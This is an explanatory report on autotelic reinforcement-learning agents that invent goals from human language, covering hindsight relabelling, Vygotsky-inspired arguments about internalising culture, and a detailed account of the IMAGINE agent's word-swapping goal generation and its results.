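# Human Language as a Source of Goals for Agents That Set Their Own

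## What is an agent that sets its own goals, and where does language come in?

An autotelic agent is a learning program that represents, chooses and pursues goals of its own making. The term comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Colas, Karch and colleagues proposed it in their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020; journal version 2022) for a family of programs developed at the intersection of robotics and machine learning. Unlike most learning programs, which get a task from an engineer, an autotelic agent gets only a world to act in and has to find out what it can learn to do there. It usually chooses a goal by a weighted random draw from a set of candidates.

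Since 2020, some researchers have tried to shape these goals through human language, hoping the agent will then choose goals that people recognise and care about. The agent receives descriptions of what it has done, or takes suggestions from a language model trained on human text. This section first explains the underlying mechanisms, using the example of a household robot, a single arm on a kitchen worktop within reach of a mug, a shelf, a sink, a potted fern and a desk lamp with a telescopic neck.

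### Reward, goals and failed attempts

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each moment the kitchen is in some state $s$ (where everything stands), the robot takes an action $a$, such as moving the gripper, and the kitchen changes to a new state $s'$. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns that step a number. The robot's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, changes with experience to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The total from time $t$ is $\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} R(s_{i-1}, a_i, s_i)$, where the discount $\gamma$ satisfies $0 < \gamma \le 1$. An engineer who wants the mug on the shelf writes a reward function that returns 1 when the mug is there and 0 otherwise. The robot has no access to the function, only to the numbers its actions produce.

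A robot that learns this way can only put the mug on the shelf. A goal-conditioned policy is more flexible because it takes the current goal as one of its inputs, so one network can handle both "mug on the shelf" and "mug beside the sink", and what it learns about gripping handles helps with both. The reward function then has to take the goal as an input too. The survey by Colas and colleagues therefore defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact code that stands for the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. Both are necessary, because the code alone doesn't define what counts as success or failure.

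When the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a beginner hardly ever gets the 1. *GCHR* (2025), a recent paper on training goal-conditioned policies, still lists the lack of a learning signal from failed attempts among the field's fundamental difficulties. The standard remedy is relabelling, which means describing a finished attempt by the goals it did achieve. Suppose the robot aims for the shelf, fumbles, and leaves the mug beside the sink. The attempt teaches it almost nothing about reaching the shelf, but it is a successful example of putting a mug beside the sink, so the robot can store it under that goal as well. This is valid because the goal affects what the robot does but not how mugs slide, so the recorded movements are equally good evidence about either goal.

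*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) showed how much relabelling can matter, using a deliberately simple problem. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a penalty at every step until the row matches a target row. A standard algorithm solved the problem only for rows of up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling solved it for rows of up to 50. The paper also found that training depended on relabelling in simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and lifting an object to a point in the air).

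Their method assumes that, for any state, it is easy to name a goal which that state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are positions, since the robot can record where the mug ended up, but when goals are in words, someone or something has to supply a sentence that fits.

### The four jobs of an autotelic agent

So far the engineer still picks the goals. Intrinsic motivation replaces the engineer with an internal reward for novelty, surprise or improvement rather than for an outside task. There are two kinds, and only the second involves goals. Knowledge-based motivation rewards the robot when its predictions about the world are wrong, for example when it turns the tap and something unexpected happens. Competence-based motivation rewards the robot for achieving goals that it set itself. An autotelic agent combines competence-based motivation with a goal-conditioned policy.

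The agent therefore has four jobs. It must represent goals, which means having both the code and the test for a goal such as "mug beside the sink". It must generate goals, which requires some notion of which codes are valid (a mug can be on the worktop but not inside the wall). It must select one to practise now. It must also learn to achieve its goals, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Goal selection matters because a kitchen offers far more goals than a robot has time to practise. Many agents choose goals by learning progress, the speed at which their success on a goal is changing. Progress is zero if the robot already puts the mug beside the sink every time, and also zero for touching a ceiling it cannot reach. If its success with the shelf has recently risen from one attempt in ten to four in ten, the robot practises that goal. Choosing goals of medium difficulty works less well,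 because a mug that skids at random on a wet worktop and lands on target half the time will always seem moderately difficult, even though the robot has nothing more to learn. Some agents use the absolute size of the change, so they also practise skills that are getting worse.

Not every autotelic agent does all four jobs. The survey counts an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers have fixed the codes, the range of valid goals and the reward functions. Of the 27 systems in its closing table, 12 use ready-made codes and reward functions, nine learn the codes but not the reward functions, and six learn both. An agent that "sets its own goals" can therefore be one that only picks coordinates from a range somebody else chose.

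### Why earlier agents stayed close to what they had seen

Suppose the robot has to come up with its goals unaided, from nothing but its camera. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built a system of this kind, called RIG. The robot first moves at random and records images. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can expand such a list back into an image, trains on these recordings. Its training pushes the lists towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that drawing a fresh list is easy. Each draw becomes a goal. The reward is the negative distance between the list for the current camera image, $z$, and the list for the goal, $z_g$:

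$$r = -\lVert z - z_g \rVert$$

RIG compresses images because raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity. Two views of a kitchen can match in everything that matters and still differ in most of their pixels. RIG also relabels past attempts with substitute goals, half taken from later moments of the same attempt and half newly sampled. It learned manipulation skills on a physical robot from images alone, without a hand-written reward for each task, which was an advance.

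The goals are less "imagined" than the title suggests, however, because the robot draws them from a model of images it has already collected. If it has recorded the mug at the left and the right of the worktop, it may well draw a goal with the mug in the middle. It has no good way to draw the mug on top of a cupboard that it has never reached, or the fern at twice its height. Agents that keep past states and reuse them as goals have the same limitation. The survey describes such goals as lying within the convex hull of those already encountered, which means they are blends of old outcomes. Colas and colleagues found this to be true of nearly every method they reviewed, and argued that it severely limits exploration.

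The agent is limited in the goals it proposes, but not necessarily in the goals it could reach. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that a goal-conditioned network can learn to reach a goal it never observed in training, so such a robot might manage the cupboard if that ever became its goal.

An image-based agent may also be unable to return to a state it has seen. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) identifies this as a key weakness of RIG, which treats every state in its recordings as reachable at any time. If a white mug in the recordings breaks and is replaced by a blue one, the robot will keep setting goals that feature the white one. Tying each goal to the present scene helps, but *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) describes this as a partial remedy and still lists implausible and unreachable goals as a problem.

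### What a sentence adds

A robot's goal could be a photograph of a kitchen to reproduce or a sentence such as "grow any plant". The sentence comes from *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), which introduced IMAGINE, an agent that built new goals out of sentences from a simulated caregiver. The robot achieves the sentence's goal if at least one plant gets bigger, by any amount, wherever the mug is. To match the photograph, it would need the same fern at the same height, the mug handle at the same angle and the light as it was that afternoon. The robot can't control many of these details, and nothing in the photograph marks the fern as the part that matters. The sentence would also work as a goal in another kitchen, where the photograph would be useless.

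A goal can fix one property and ignore the rest without being put into words. Andrychowicz and colleagues treat a goal as a yes-or-no test on states, and the test can check something as narrow as a single coordinate. An engineer could write "some plant is taller than at the start" in a line of code. The advantage of language is that people already have the words and can recombine them, so nobody has to design a new format for each new kind of goal. Some systems in the survey also combine known goals without sentences, using AND, OR and NOT, but according to the survey they fall well short of the variety such combinations could have.

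Language goals also have drawbacks. An agent whose goal is a photograph can roughly judge success by how closely its situation matches the photograph, but an agent whose goal is a sentence needs some way to learn which states make "grow any plant" true. Sentences are also poorly suited to specifying exact positions. The IMAGINE paper acknowledges that agents with language goals and agents with image goals address different problems, and argues that no easy or fair comparison between them exists. The case for language goals therefore rests on what language can express, rather than on evidence that they outperform image goals.

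### Two uses of language

The robot can encounter a sentence in two ways. One is when somebody speaks to it. The speaker may give an instruction ("put the mug on the shelf"), which sets a goal for the robot, or a description ("you moved the fern"), which lets the robot choose its own. A social partner is a person, or a program standing in for one, who describes what the agent has done. These descriptions fill the gap that relabelling left open, because they supply a sentence that fits the state, and the robot can store that sentence and use it as a goal later.

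In the other, the robot forms a sentence that nobody has said to it. It has been given "move the fern", "grow the fern" and "move the lamp". Since "move" and "grow" both appear before "the fern", it replaces "move" with "grow" in the third sentence and gets "grow the lamp". This is goal imagination, which means forming a goal that the agent has neither achieved nor been told about, here by recombining language. The new goal is out-of-distribution, meaning outside the set that the agent has experienced or heard described. Pursuing it requires systematic generalisation, which is understanding a new combination of known words from the meanings of its parts.

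*Towards Vygotskian Autotelic Agents*, a thesis on agents that set their own goals, distinguishes communicative and cognitive uses of language. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, similarly distinguish extractive models, which exploit language from others, from productive models, with which an agent produces language for itself. The idea that people turn speech from others into a tool of their own comes from developmental psychology. In a later variant, described in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, a language model writes the goals as code for reward functions.

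When a person says "grow the fern", they mean something by it, and the robot can interpret that correctly or incorrectly. Nobody meant anything by "grow the lamp", so any meaning the phrase has comes from the English language.

### Three demands on a self-set goal

Do goals made from human language keep the meaning that people intend, or does recombination carry them beyond it? This report divides that question into three, which can have different answers and rest on different evidence. For any goal an agent sets itself, the three questions are whether people can understand it (understandable), whether the agent's test for success agrees with theirs (correctly judged), and whether they would want it pursued (wanted). This division is the report's own, not an established scheme in the literature.

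"Grow the lamp" passes on the first count, because any English speaker knows what would have to happen for it to come true. Suppose that the robot learned its test for "grow" entirely from ferns, and that the test came to detect an increase in height. If the robot pulls up the lamp's telescopic neck, the test returns a success, and the policy learns to repeat the action. A person watching would say that the lamp had not grown. Nobody in the household would have asked for this, especially if the robot began by watering the lamp, as it had watered the fern.

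IMAGINE invents goals by recombining words it already knows. It produced the goal "grow red lamp", which is impossible in its simulated world, and tried to grow furniture by bringing it supplies. Its learned test for success also did much worse on kinds of goal it had not trained on.

The technical definitions, which pair a goal's code with a test of success, leave out whether anyone wants the goal. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that decided everything alone, with no regard for human needs, would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose letting teachers influence which goals the agent represents and how often it picks them. A better test of success would not replace that influence. If the robot had a test that measured real growth, it would correctly judge that it always fails to "grow the lamp", but it would keep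 pouring water over an electrical appliance.

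## Why would human language and culture shape the goals an agent invents?

In their 2022 paper on internalising language and culture, Colas and colleagues argue that an agent that learns through people's language will also take on what those people care about, so the goals it invents will be recognisably human. Language would then be more than a convenient way to write goals down. Their argument draws on the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky, who gave different accounts of how children learn to think.

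### Learning from things and learning from people

In Piaget's account, children learn by acting on the physical world, setting goals and building an understanding from the results. Most autotelic agents learn this way, and Colas and colleagues think this is partly why the agents' goals stay so close to what has already happened.

The Soviet psychologist Vygotsky thought that higher mental abilities come from dealing with other people. Each ability appears first between the child and someone else, and only later inside the child. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas et al., 2023) gives counting as an example. A child first counts aloud with an adult's guidance, and later counts silently without it. The adult's help matters most in what Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the tasks a child can manage with help but not alone. The psychologist Jerome Bruner called this kind of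 help scaffolding. An adult helping a child build a pyramid of blocks may start by building in front of the child to get their attention, then pass blocks over, then only make suggestions, and finally just confirm that the child is doing it right.

According to Vygotsky, the child internalizes the adult's side of these exchanges. After often hearing "the big one goes at the bottom", the child begins to say such things aloud when nobody is listening. Psychologists call this private speech. It gets shorter and quieter until it becomes silent inner speech. Sigaud and colleagues report that children use private speech to plan, and use it more when a task gets harder. In effect, the child has built a model of the adult to use for guidance when the adult is away.

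Colas and colleagues propose that artificial agents should develop as children do, by taking in language. They start from the premise that people develop some of their most impressive abilities through language. Language has a structure, with words that group things together and sentences whose parts people can recombine. It also has content, because a culture's stories and everyday remarks convey its customs and what its members find worth noticing. A learner that takes in language should acquire both, so if agents can learn from language as children do, their goals should become more abstract and varied and reflect human interests.

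The last step of the argument is an analogy between children and programs. To support it, Colas and colleagues collect a good deal of machine-learning evidence that agents pick up the structure of language, but much less that agents pick up values.

### Taking in language and producing it

An extractive model is a part of the agent, such as its policy or reward function, that receives language from outside and changes as it learns to use it. Suppose people keep asking the household robot to pick up red things, sometimes a mug and sometimes a cloth. The policy learns to use colour because colour determines which grasp earns the reward, so nobody has to program a definition of red. Agents trained this way can also handle new combinations. For example, Colas and colleagues describe agents that learned to grasp blue objects and put green objects on a table, and could then grasp green ones and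 put blue ones on the table without practising either. Language also helps with exploration. An agent that seeks new images may get stuck watching leaves move in the wind, because the images keep changing. Seeking new descriptions instead makes this less likely, since a description of the scene hardly changes.

An agent with only extractive models depends on someone to supply the sentences, while a productive model generates them for the agent's own use. Colas and colleagues found four kinds of productive model in the literature, which generate descriptions of what the agent did, plans, explanations and new goals. Their example of a model that generates new goals is IMAGINE. Some productive models output a complete sentence that another part of the agent takes as input. In others, the agent never uses the sentence, and a network is trained to produce it only to improve the network's internal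 representations. Colas and colleagues count both as inner speech.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides (2026)* applies this idea to agents that imitate demonstrated behaviour. A model that takes in images and produces text takes the adult's role by describing the behaviour. A second network learns to generate a compressed code for those descriptions from the behaviour alone, so the agent no longer needs the first model. When it runs, the agent starts with no inner speech and generates a new code at regular intervals from its recent behaviour.

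This is close to Vygotsky's account, in which speech is also abbreviated as it is internalised, and it shows a drawback of internalising language. People nearby can follow private speech, but a compressed code is a list of numbers that someone would have to translate. The system imitates behaviour and does not invent goals, but if an agent stored its own goals this way, people would be unable to read them even though they came from human language.

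### Inheritance and individuality

Colas and colleagues write that agents brought up in human culture will learn "our cultural norms, values, customs, interests, and thought processes", none of which they could learn in isolation. They explain that culture would shape the agents' goals because people describe some things and ignore others. Someone in the kitchen might remark that the robot has moved the mug, but would hardly remark that the mug is now 31 centimetres from the wall. If the robot builds its goals from such remarks, they will be about mugs and moving things, so it picks up the household's categories and habits of attention without anybody teaching them.

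This seems plausible, but a habit of paying attention to something is different from a value. Suppose that the robot drops the mug and a dismayed person says "you broke the mug". A robot that turns descriptions into goals, as IMAGINE does, would store "break the mug" alongside "move the mug". The person's dismay conveys that breaking the mug was bad, but the robot does not use it. Sigaud and colleagues list, among the questions that remain largely unaddressed, how an agent could learn whether subtle feedback, such as an attitude or a nuance of wording, is positive or negative.

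They also write that language gives an agent "individuality and open-endedness", which seems to point the other way. In their account, an agent takes over its partner's way of representing goals when it learns what the partner's descriptions mean, but when it uses language for itself, it can generate goals that its tutor never mentioned. The same inner language is supposed to make the agent more like the people around it and also let it depart from them. Colas and Oudeyer also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so these are not the views of rival camps.

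An agent can draw its goals from human language and still invent them if it inherits the words and composes the sentences itself. But people's norms mostly concern whole situations. Nobody in a household objects to water or to lamps, though they would object to watering the lamp. The freer the agent is to recombine words, the less we can infer from its inherited vocabulary about whether people would accept the result. A goal made of human words is surely still much closer to human interests than an arbitrary arrangement of pixels. That is a good reason to expect goals that people can understand, but a weaker reason to expect goals that they want.

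The teaching that Sigaud and colleagues recommend might ease the tension. They describe a protocol called Help Me Explore, in which a program tutors an agent that arranges five blocks. The tutor tracks which arrangements the agent has discovered, proposes one at the edge of that set and, if the agent succeeds, proposes another one block move beyond it. The agent practises these as well as goals it has found itself. When the experimenters varied the share of episodes led by the tutor from none to all, a moderate share worked best.

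This is evidence that guidance and independence can work together to build skills. It is weak evidence about values, since the goals were arrangements of blocks rather than sentences, and nobody had any reason to object to them. The agent also immediately pursued whatever the tutor proposed. Sigaud and colleagues think that a more realistic agent would need a way to choose between its own goals and the tutor's, and that agents with different settings would be more or less teachable, as children are. Somebody would then have to set the parameter that determines how far an agent follows its upbringing.

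### What language does for thought

How much we can conclude from the argument depends partly on the role language plays in thought. One extreme view is that language only conveys thoughts people already have, and the other is that people can think only in language. Colas and colleagues take a position between these and draw on three philosophers' accounts.

Daniel Dennett held that exposure to language reorganises the brain, like installing a program that works step by step on hardware that does many things at once. Peter Carruthers suggested that language may have evolved as a separate module for exchanging thoughts with others. When a person activates the module from within, the result is inner speech, which other parts of the mind can use, so some thinking takes place in language. Andy Clark takes the more modest view that language does not change how the brain computes, but turns some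 hard problems into ones the brain can already solve, much as pen and paper make long division manageable.

Clark's view is enough to explain how an agent can invent goals with language. An agent can more easily swap one word for another than imagine a new state of a kitchen as a set of positions and pixels. Colas and colleagues describe IMAGINE in these terms, as a method that translates the problem into language, solves it there and translates the answer back. They also cite Carruthers, because the recombined sentences work as thoughts inside the agent. But the method would still work if human thinking involved nothing similar.

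The claim about values requires something closer to Dennett's view, since exposure to language has to change the learner itself. Colas and colleagues attribute "better alignment with human values, norms and customs" to his thesis, but the effects of exposure they document are all abilities, such as abstraction, generalisation to new combinations and breaking a task into steps. An agent could have all these abilities and still want anything. The argument therefore needs a stronger claim than Dennett's, that language changes what a learner pursues as well as how it thinks.

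The view that people think in language is also disputed. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence from neuroscience and related fields for a double dissociation, meaning that language and thought can each operate without the other. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts and serves mainly for communicating with oneself, though he argues from linguistic theory and aesthetics rather than new measurements. Drijvers, Small and Skipper contend that language is widely distributed across the brain, which, if true, would make it harder to separate from other brain functions. Fedorenko and two co-authors replied to them in 2025.

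If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, Carruthers's account is hard to defend as a theory of how people think. Dennett's is easier to defend, because a child might need language to develop an ability that an adult can then use without it. A programmer can build an agent that plans in sentences whether or not people do, but the inference from children to machines would be weaker.

### Exposure and correction

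In Vygotsky's account, a child learns from someone who is paying attention to that child and can notice a misunderstanding, which a book cannot do. Colas and colleagues make little of this difference. They describe books, films and the internet as "a thousand virtual social partners", and suggest that agents could use language models, trained on such material, as stand-ins for human culture.

In *LLMs and the ZPD* (zone of proximal development), Wallis (2026) uses Vygotsky to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In his example, a small child named Amara makes a noise that could be "duck" or "yuk". Her grandfather assumes she means something, decides she wants to see the ducks, and takes her to the pond. If he has guessed wrong, she lets him know. She learns what the noise does because he always treats it as meaningful and acts on it. Wallis argues that language models have not had this kind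 of teaching and so do only what Vygotsky's circle called "primitive thinking", continuing familiar practices without reasoning about things and concepts.

His evidence for that verdict is weak. It includes a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way by recalling past sequences of behaviour, and an account of how an old model, GPT-3.5, might play chess by completing games. Neither shows that current models lack concepts. His observation about the grandfather still matters here, because predicting the next word of a text involves no partner who responds to the learner.

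Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. They observed that language models often fail to learn from corrections during a conversation, so they turned maths problems into dialogues of up to four turns between a "student" model and a "teacher" model. The teacher had the correct answer and gave guidance, and the student received a reward only if it solved the problem before the dialogue ended. For comparison, they trained the same model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, to answer in a single turn.

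In one test, the model received a maths problem piece by piece over several turns. The original model scored 62.7 this way, compared with 92.0 when it had the whole problem at once. Single-turn reinforcement learning raised the first score only to 63.7, while training in dialogues raised it to 69.9. Practice with corrections in maths also improved the model's use of feedback in coding, and vice versa. The teacher used in training did not have to be stronger than the student, so what seems to matter is that the teacher has the right answer and responds to mistakes.

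These results suggest that a model trained on an enormous amount of text can still be poor at learning from correction, but they do not show that training on text is the cause. Cook and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the further training models usually receive may weaken their ability to use feedback, so the original model may have lost a skill it once had. The experiment also depends on problems with checkable answers. Whether a goal is considerate can't be checked in the same way, and Cook and colleagues leave subjective tasks to future work.

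Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that shares three authors with Cook's, that the quality of the partner matters too. They think a model's private reasoning is an internalised version of the conversations it trained on, so a model whose partner flatters it will be poor at criticising its own reasoning. They offer this as a hypothesis, and say it would be refuted if models trained on solitary reasoning did as well on unfamiliar tasks as models trained on records of disputes.

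Their point also applies to autotelic agents, though they do not discuss this. Sigaud and colleagues note that the simulated partner in IMAGINE gives the agent no direct incentive to prefer one goal over another. If an agent internalised such a partner, its inner speech could include names for goals but never objections to them. Colas and colleagues come close to acknowledging this gap. They list corrections among the kinds of language that agents should learn to produce for themselves, and observe that existing systems cover only a few cases.

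The SocialAI School, a set of small simulated worlds built by Kovač and colleagues, tests some of the abilities a learner needs to benefit from a partner. In one experiment, a scripted character pointed to the object that would give access to an apple. Agents learned to follow the pointing with five kinds of object, and separately learned to use a door, succeeding 95.2% of the time in training. When the character pointed to one of two doors, they succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is about chance. A 2023 version of GPT-4, told the colour of the right box, chose correctly in 75% of 20 trials, and in 55% when its worked examples involved other objects. Twenty trials with simple prompts are too few to draw strong conclusions about language models, as Kovač and colleagues more or less acknowledge. The result for the other agents is firmer, and suggests that an agent can learn to respond to a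 social signal without learning what it means.

Teaching helped when the experimenters arranged it well. Agents that began with easier versions of a task, in which the character did more of the work, went on to solve the full version, while agents that started with the full version did not. This supports Bruner's idea of scaffolding, at least for skills.

### Knowing a norm and following it

An anthropologist can know a village's customs in detail without feeling bound by any of them. An agent that learned human norms from text might be in the same position.

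According to the psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose work Kovač and colleagues summarise, children begin to be bound by norms at around the age of three, when they start to think as members of a group. Children of that age protest when someone breaks the rules of a game: "No! It does not go like this!" At about four, they begin to regulate themselves by norms, arguably by reversing roles and giving themselves the instructions that an adult used to give. Tomasello holds that children learn from others partly because they want to belong and conform. This is one proposed explanation for why four-year-olds will copy a pointless extra step in a demonstration of pouring rice, though psychologists still disagree about it.

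Kovač and colleagues tested role reversal in simulation. One participant pushed a marble across a room and the other pushed it on to a target. Agents that had learned one role did not learn the other any faster than agents that had practised alone with the marble, whereas children in a comparable experiment did benefit. If self-regulation comes from taking over the adult's role, these agents lacked a prerequisite for it. The experiments stop there because the SocialAI School concentrates on abilities that appear before or around nine months of age and leaves norms and morality to later work.

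An autotelic agent also lacks a motive to choose goals people approve of, because it typically picks goals by novelty or learning progress. Suppose the robot has read that nobody should pour water on a lamp. If it is quickly getting better at aiming the watering can, and it selects goals by learning progress, it will still favour pouring water on the lamp. The prohibition would make a difference only if a designer built it into the way the robot selects goals.

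Colas and colleagues could answer that knowledge of a culture works earlier, by determining which goals occur to the agent at all. Cultural information narrows a search, as when someone who needs a knife looks in the kitchen. A robot that gets its ideas from human text may seldom think of watering lamps, because people seldom write about it. But this influence makes some goals rare without ruling them out, and people write a great deal about things they forbid. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also reports that learning from human text does not guarantee human preferences among goals.

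Colas and colleagues concede part of this in their list of open challenges. They write that "mere exposure to culture might not be sufficient" to produce truly autonomous social learners, and that engineers may have to build in mechanisms such as the ability to share a goal with a partner. They also want agents to live in much richer social worlds that include people, and to pursue goals that last longer than a single episode. Human cultures help people persist with distant goals by rewarding them along the way, for instance with school grades, and an agent might need something similar.

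Another of their challenges, that culture can be wrong, brings back the tension between inheritance and individuality. Their example is astronomy, where cultural support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. They therefore want agents to think critically, test what they read against experience, and edit their cultural models in negotiation with others. This is sensible for facts about the world, because the robot can open a drawer and see whether the knives are there. But it can't test in the same way whether people are right to object to a goal. If it poured water on the lamp, it would see what happens to the lamp, but it would still have to ask someone whether that was acceptable.

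## How did IMAGINE make new goals from sentences it had heard, and what did it do with them?

The attempt to have agents invent goals by recombining sentences began with IMAGINE (Intrinsic Motivations And Goal INvention for Exploration), which Colas and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. As far as its designers knew, nobody had used recombined language to drive an agent's exploration before. One reviewer thought this claimed too much and pointed to a 2019 system that used language to organise long tasks, though that system did not invent the tasks.

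IMAGINE starts with no knowledge of words or of how objects behave. Its designers left out pre-trained language models because they wanted to model how a child goes from hearing sentences to making up new ones. Everything the agent does with language therefore comes from fewer than two hundred short sentences and the designers' choices about how to process them.

### A small world with a helpful partner

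The agent is a small disc in Playground, a flat square world. It starts in the middle, and at each step it can slide a short distance and open or close a gripper. Each episode (one attempt from a fresh start) begins with three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals (including a dog, a fly and a human), ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, water and food. Every object is some shade of red, blue or green. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

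Instead of camera images, the agent receives a list of numbers for each object. These give the object's type, colour, position and size, whether the gripper is holding it, and how much these have changed since the episode began. Without the changes, the agent couldn't tell that anything had grown. The numbers identify a cactus as a cactus but not as a plant, so the agent has to work out from its partner's sentences which objects the word "plant" covers.

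A simple grammar with three verbs (go, grasp and grow) generates the 256 goals achievable in this world, such as "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow any plant". The social partner, a scripted program, uses 192 of them in its descriptions. Colas and colleagues held back the other 64 to test whether agents could achieve goals that nobody had described to them. The held-out sentences contain only words that the agent hears in other descriptions, except for "flower", which the partner never uses.

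Of the 64 held-out goals, 44 are about growing plants or "living things", because the partner talks about animals growing but never about plants growing. Another eight contain the word "flower", four are about grasping animals in general, and four are about grasping a fly. The last four pair a familiar object with a colour it never has in any description, as in "grasp red tree".

At the end of an episode, the partner lists which of its 192 sentences are true of the final state. If the agent hears "you grasp red door", for example, it drops the "you" and has the new goal "grasp red door". At the start of an episode, the agent announces its goal and the partner sets up the scene. The partner puts in whatever object the goal mentions, adds a supply if the goal begins with "grow", and fills the remaining places at random.

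The partner does this for imagined goals too. If the agent comes up with "grow green tree", the partner provides a green tree and some water, but never mentions that plants can grow. Colas and colleagues present this as scaffolding in Vygotsky's sense, and it is a reasonable simplification for studying one mechanism at a time. But the household robot would constantly face a problem that this agent doesn't, because an invented goal may involve things that are not in the room. A reviewer asked how the partner sets up the scene when a goal is impossible. The designers specify supplies for animals and plants, but not for furniture.

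### How an episode becomes a lesson

When imagination is on, the agent draws its goals with equal probability from the sentences it has heard and the sentences it has made up. It then acts and stores each movement. When the partner describes the final state, the agent treats that state as an example of success for each sentence the partner used, and as an example of failure for every other sentence it knows. Treating the other sentences as failures is safe only because this partner never leaves out a true one.

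These examples train the reward function, which is then used to train the policy. For each stored movement, the agent uses the reward function to check 40 candidate sentences against the state. About half the time, it replaces the original goal with a sentence that fits, if it finds one. This relabelling lets the agent learn from moments that the partner never described.

The partner describes neither the held-out goals nor the impossible ones, so the reward function gets no examples of them. When the agent practises "grow green tree", the reward function judges success by extrapolating from other sentences, and the policy trains on that judgement. A reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues suggested that this can still help because a reward function that generalises to new goals is easier to learn than a policy that does. An agent that has seen animals grow may recognise that a tree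 has got bigger before it knows how to make one bigger.

### Judging one object at a time

For this to work, the reward function has to interpret sentences that it has never trained on. The designers made this easier by building the network around objects. A small recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, turns the goal into a list of 100 numbers. Another layer turns those into a set of weights between 0 and 1, $\alpha^g$, with one weight for each feature. The reward function multiplies each object's features by these weights, scores each object separately with the same network $f$, and returns success if any object scores above one half:

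$$R(s, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(o_i \odot \alpha^g) > 0.5 \text{ for some object } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $o_i$ contains the numbers for object $i$ and for the agent's own body, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Colas and colleagues inspected the weights after training and found that "grow" sentences emphasised the change in an object's size. Since one network scores every object, what it learns about size from a lion also applies to a tree. When a sentence names a dog, the weights suppress the dog entry and keep the entries for all the other types, so anything left after the multiplication indicates that the object is not a dog. The policy has much the same structure, except that it adds up the objects' contributions before choosing a movement.

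The designers compared the object-by-object network with a flat network, which takes in the whole scene as one long list. They trained both reward functions on 50,000 recorded attempts and measured them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the function catches most successes and rarely reports false ones. On goals the partner describes, the object-by-object network scored 0.98 and the flat one 0.60. On held-out goals, the scores were 0.64 and 0.22. The flat reward function was too unreliable to train a policy even on described goals, so the designers used the object-by-object version in all later experiments.

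The object-by-object design gives the agent a good deal of knowledge before it hears any language. It assumes that the world consists of separate objects that all have the same kinds of features, which suits a sentence like "grasp red cat". Colas and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that infants have some notion of objects before they can speak. That seems fair, but it means the agent's ability to understand new sentences does not come from language alone.

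### Swapping words

The agent recombines sentences using a simple rule. If two sentences it knows differ in exactly one word, it treats those two words as interchangeable and can swap one for the other in other sentences.

Suppose that the agent has heard these three sentences:

- grasp red lion
- grow red lion
- grasp green tree

The first two sentences differ only in the verb, so the program treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. Replacing "grasp" with "grow" in the third sentence produces "grow green tree", which the agent has never heard. The program removes duplicates of known sentences and adds the rest to its imagined goals. It keeps only one sentence from each cluster of near-identical sentences as a template for further swaps.

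The rule also produces nonsense. Because "go top" and "go left" differ in one word, it treats "top" and "left" as interchangeable and turns "go bottom left" into "go bottom top". "Grasp any dog" and "grasp red dog" lead it to treat "any" and "red" as interchangeable, so it turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

The rule uses only the form of sentences, not the meaning of their words, and it does not record where a swap makes sense. It learns from sentences about lions that "grasp" can become "grow", then applies the same swap to lamps. The idea comes from construction grammar, a linguistic theory that children first imitate whole patterns and then discover which words can fill the same place in them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2021), in *Vygotskian Autotelic AI*, an essay for general readers, describe the mechanism as only "crudely inspired" by such theories.

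### What the 136 new sentences were

Starting from all the described goals, the rule generates 136 new sentences. Colas and colleagues list them all, so readers can sort them.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out goals, all achievable | 56 | grow green tree; grasp any animal |
| Contradictory | 12 | go bottom top; grasp red blue thing |
| Growing furniture or supplies | 56 | grow red lamp; grow any food |
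| Places outside the grammar | 12 | go top center; go right top |

The designers describe a method of imagining goals by its coverage, the share of held-out goals that the agent imagines, and its precision, the share of imagined goals that are achievable. IMAGINE's rule produces 56 of the 64 held-out goals, a coverage of 87.5%, and misses the eight that contain "flower".

Colas and colleagues report a precision of 45%, but 56 out of 136 is 41%. They may have left out the 12 contradictory sentences, which would give 56 out of 124, or 45%, but they do not explain the figure. The difference does not affect their conclusions.

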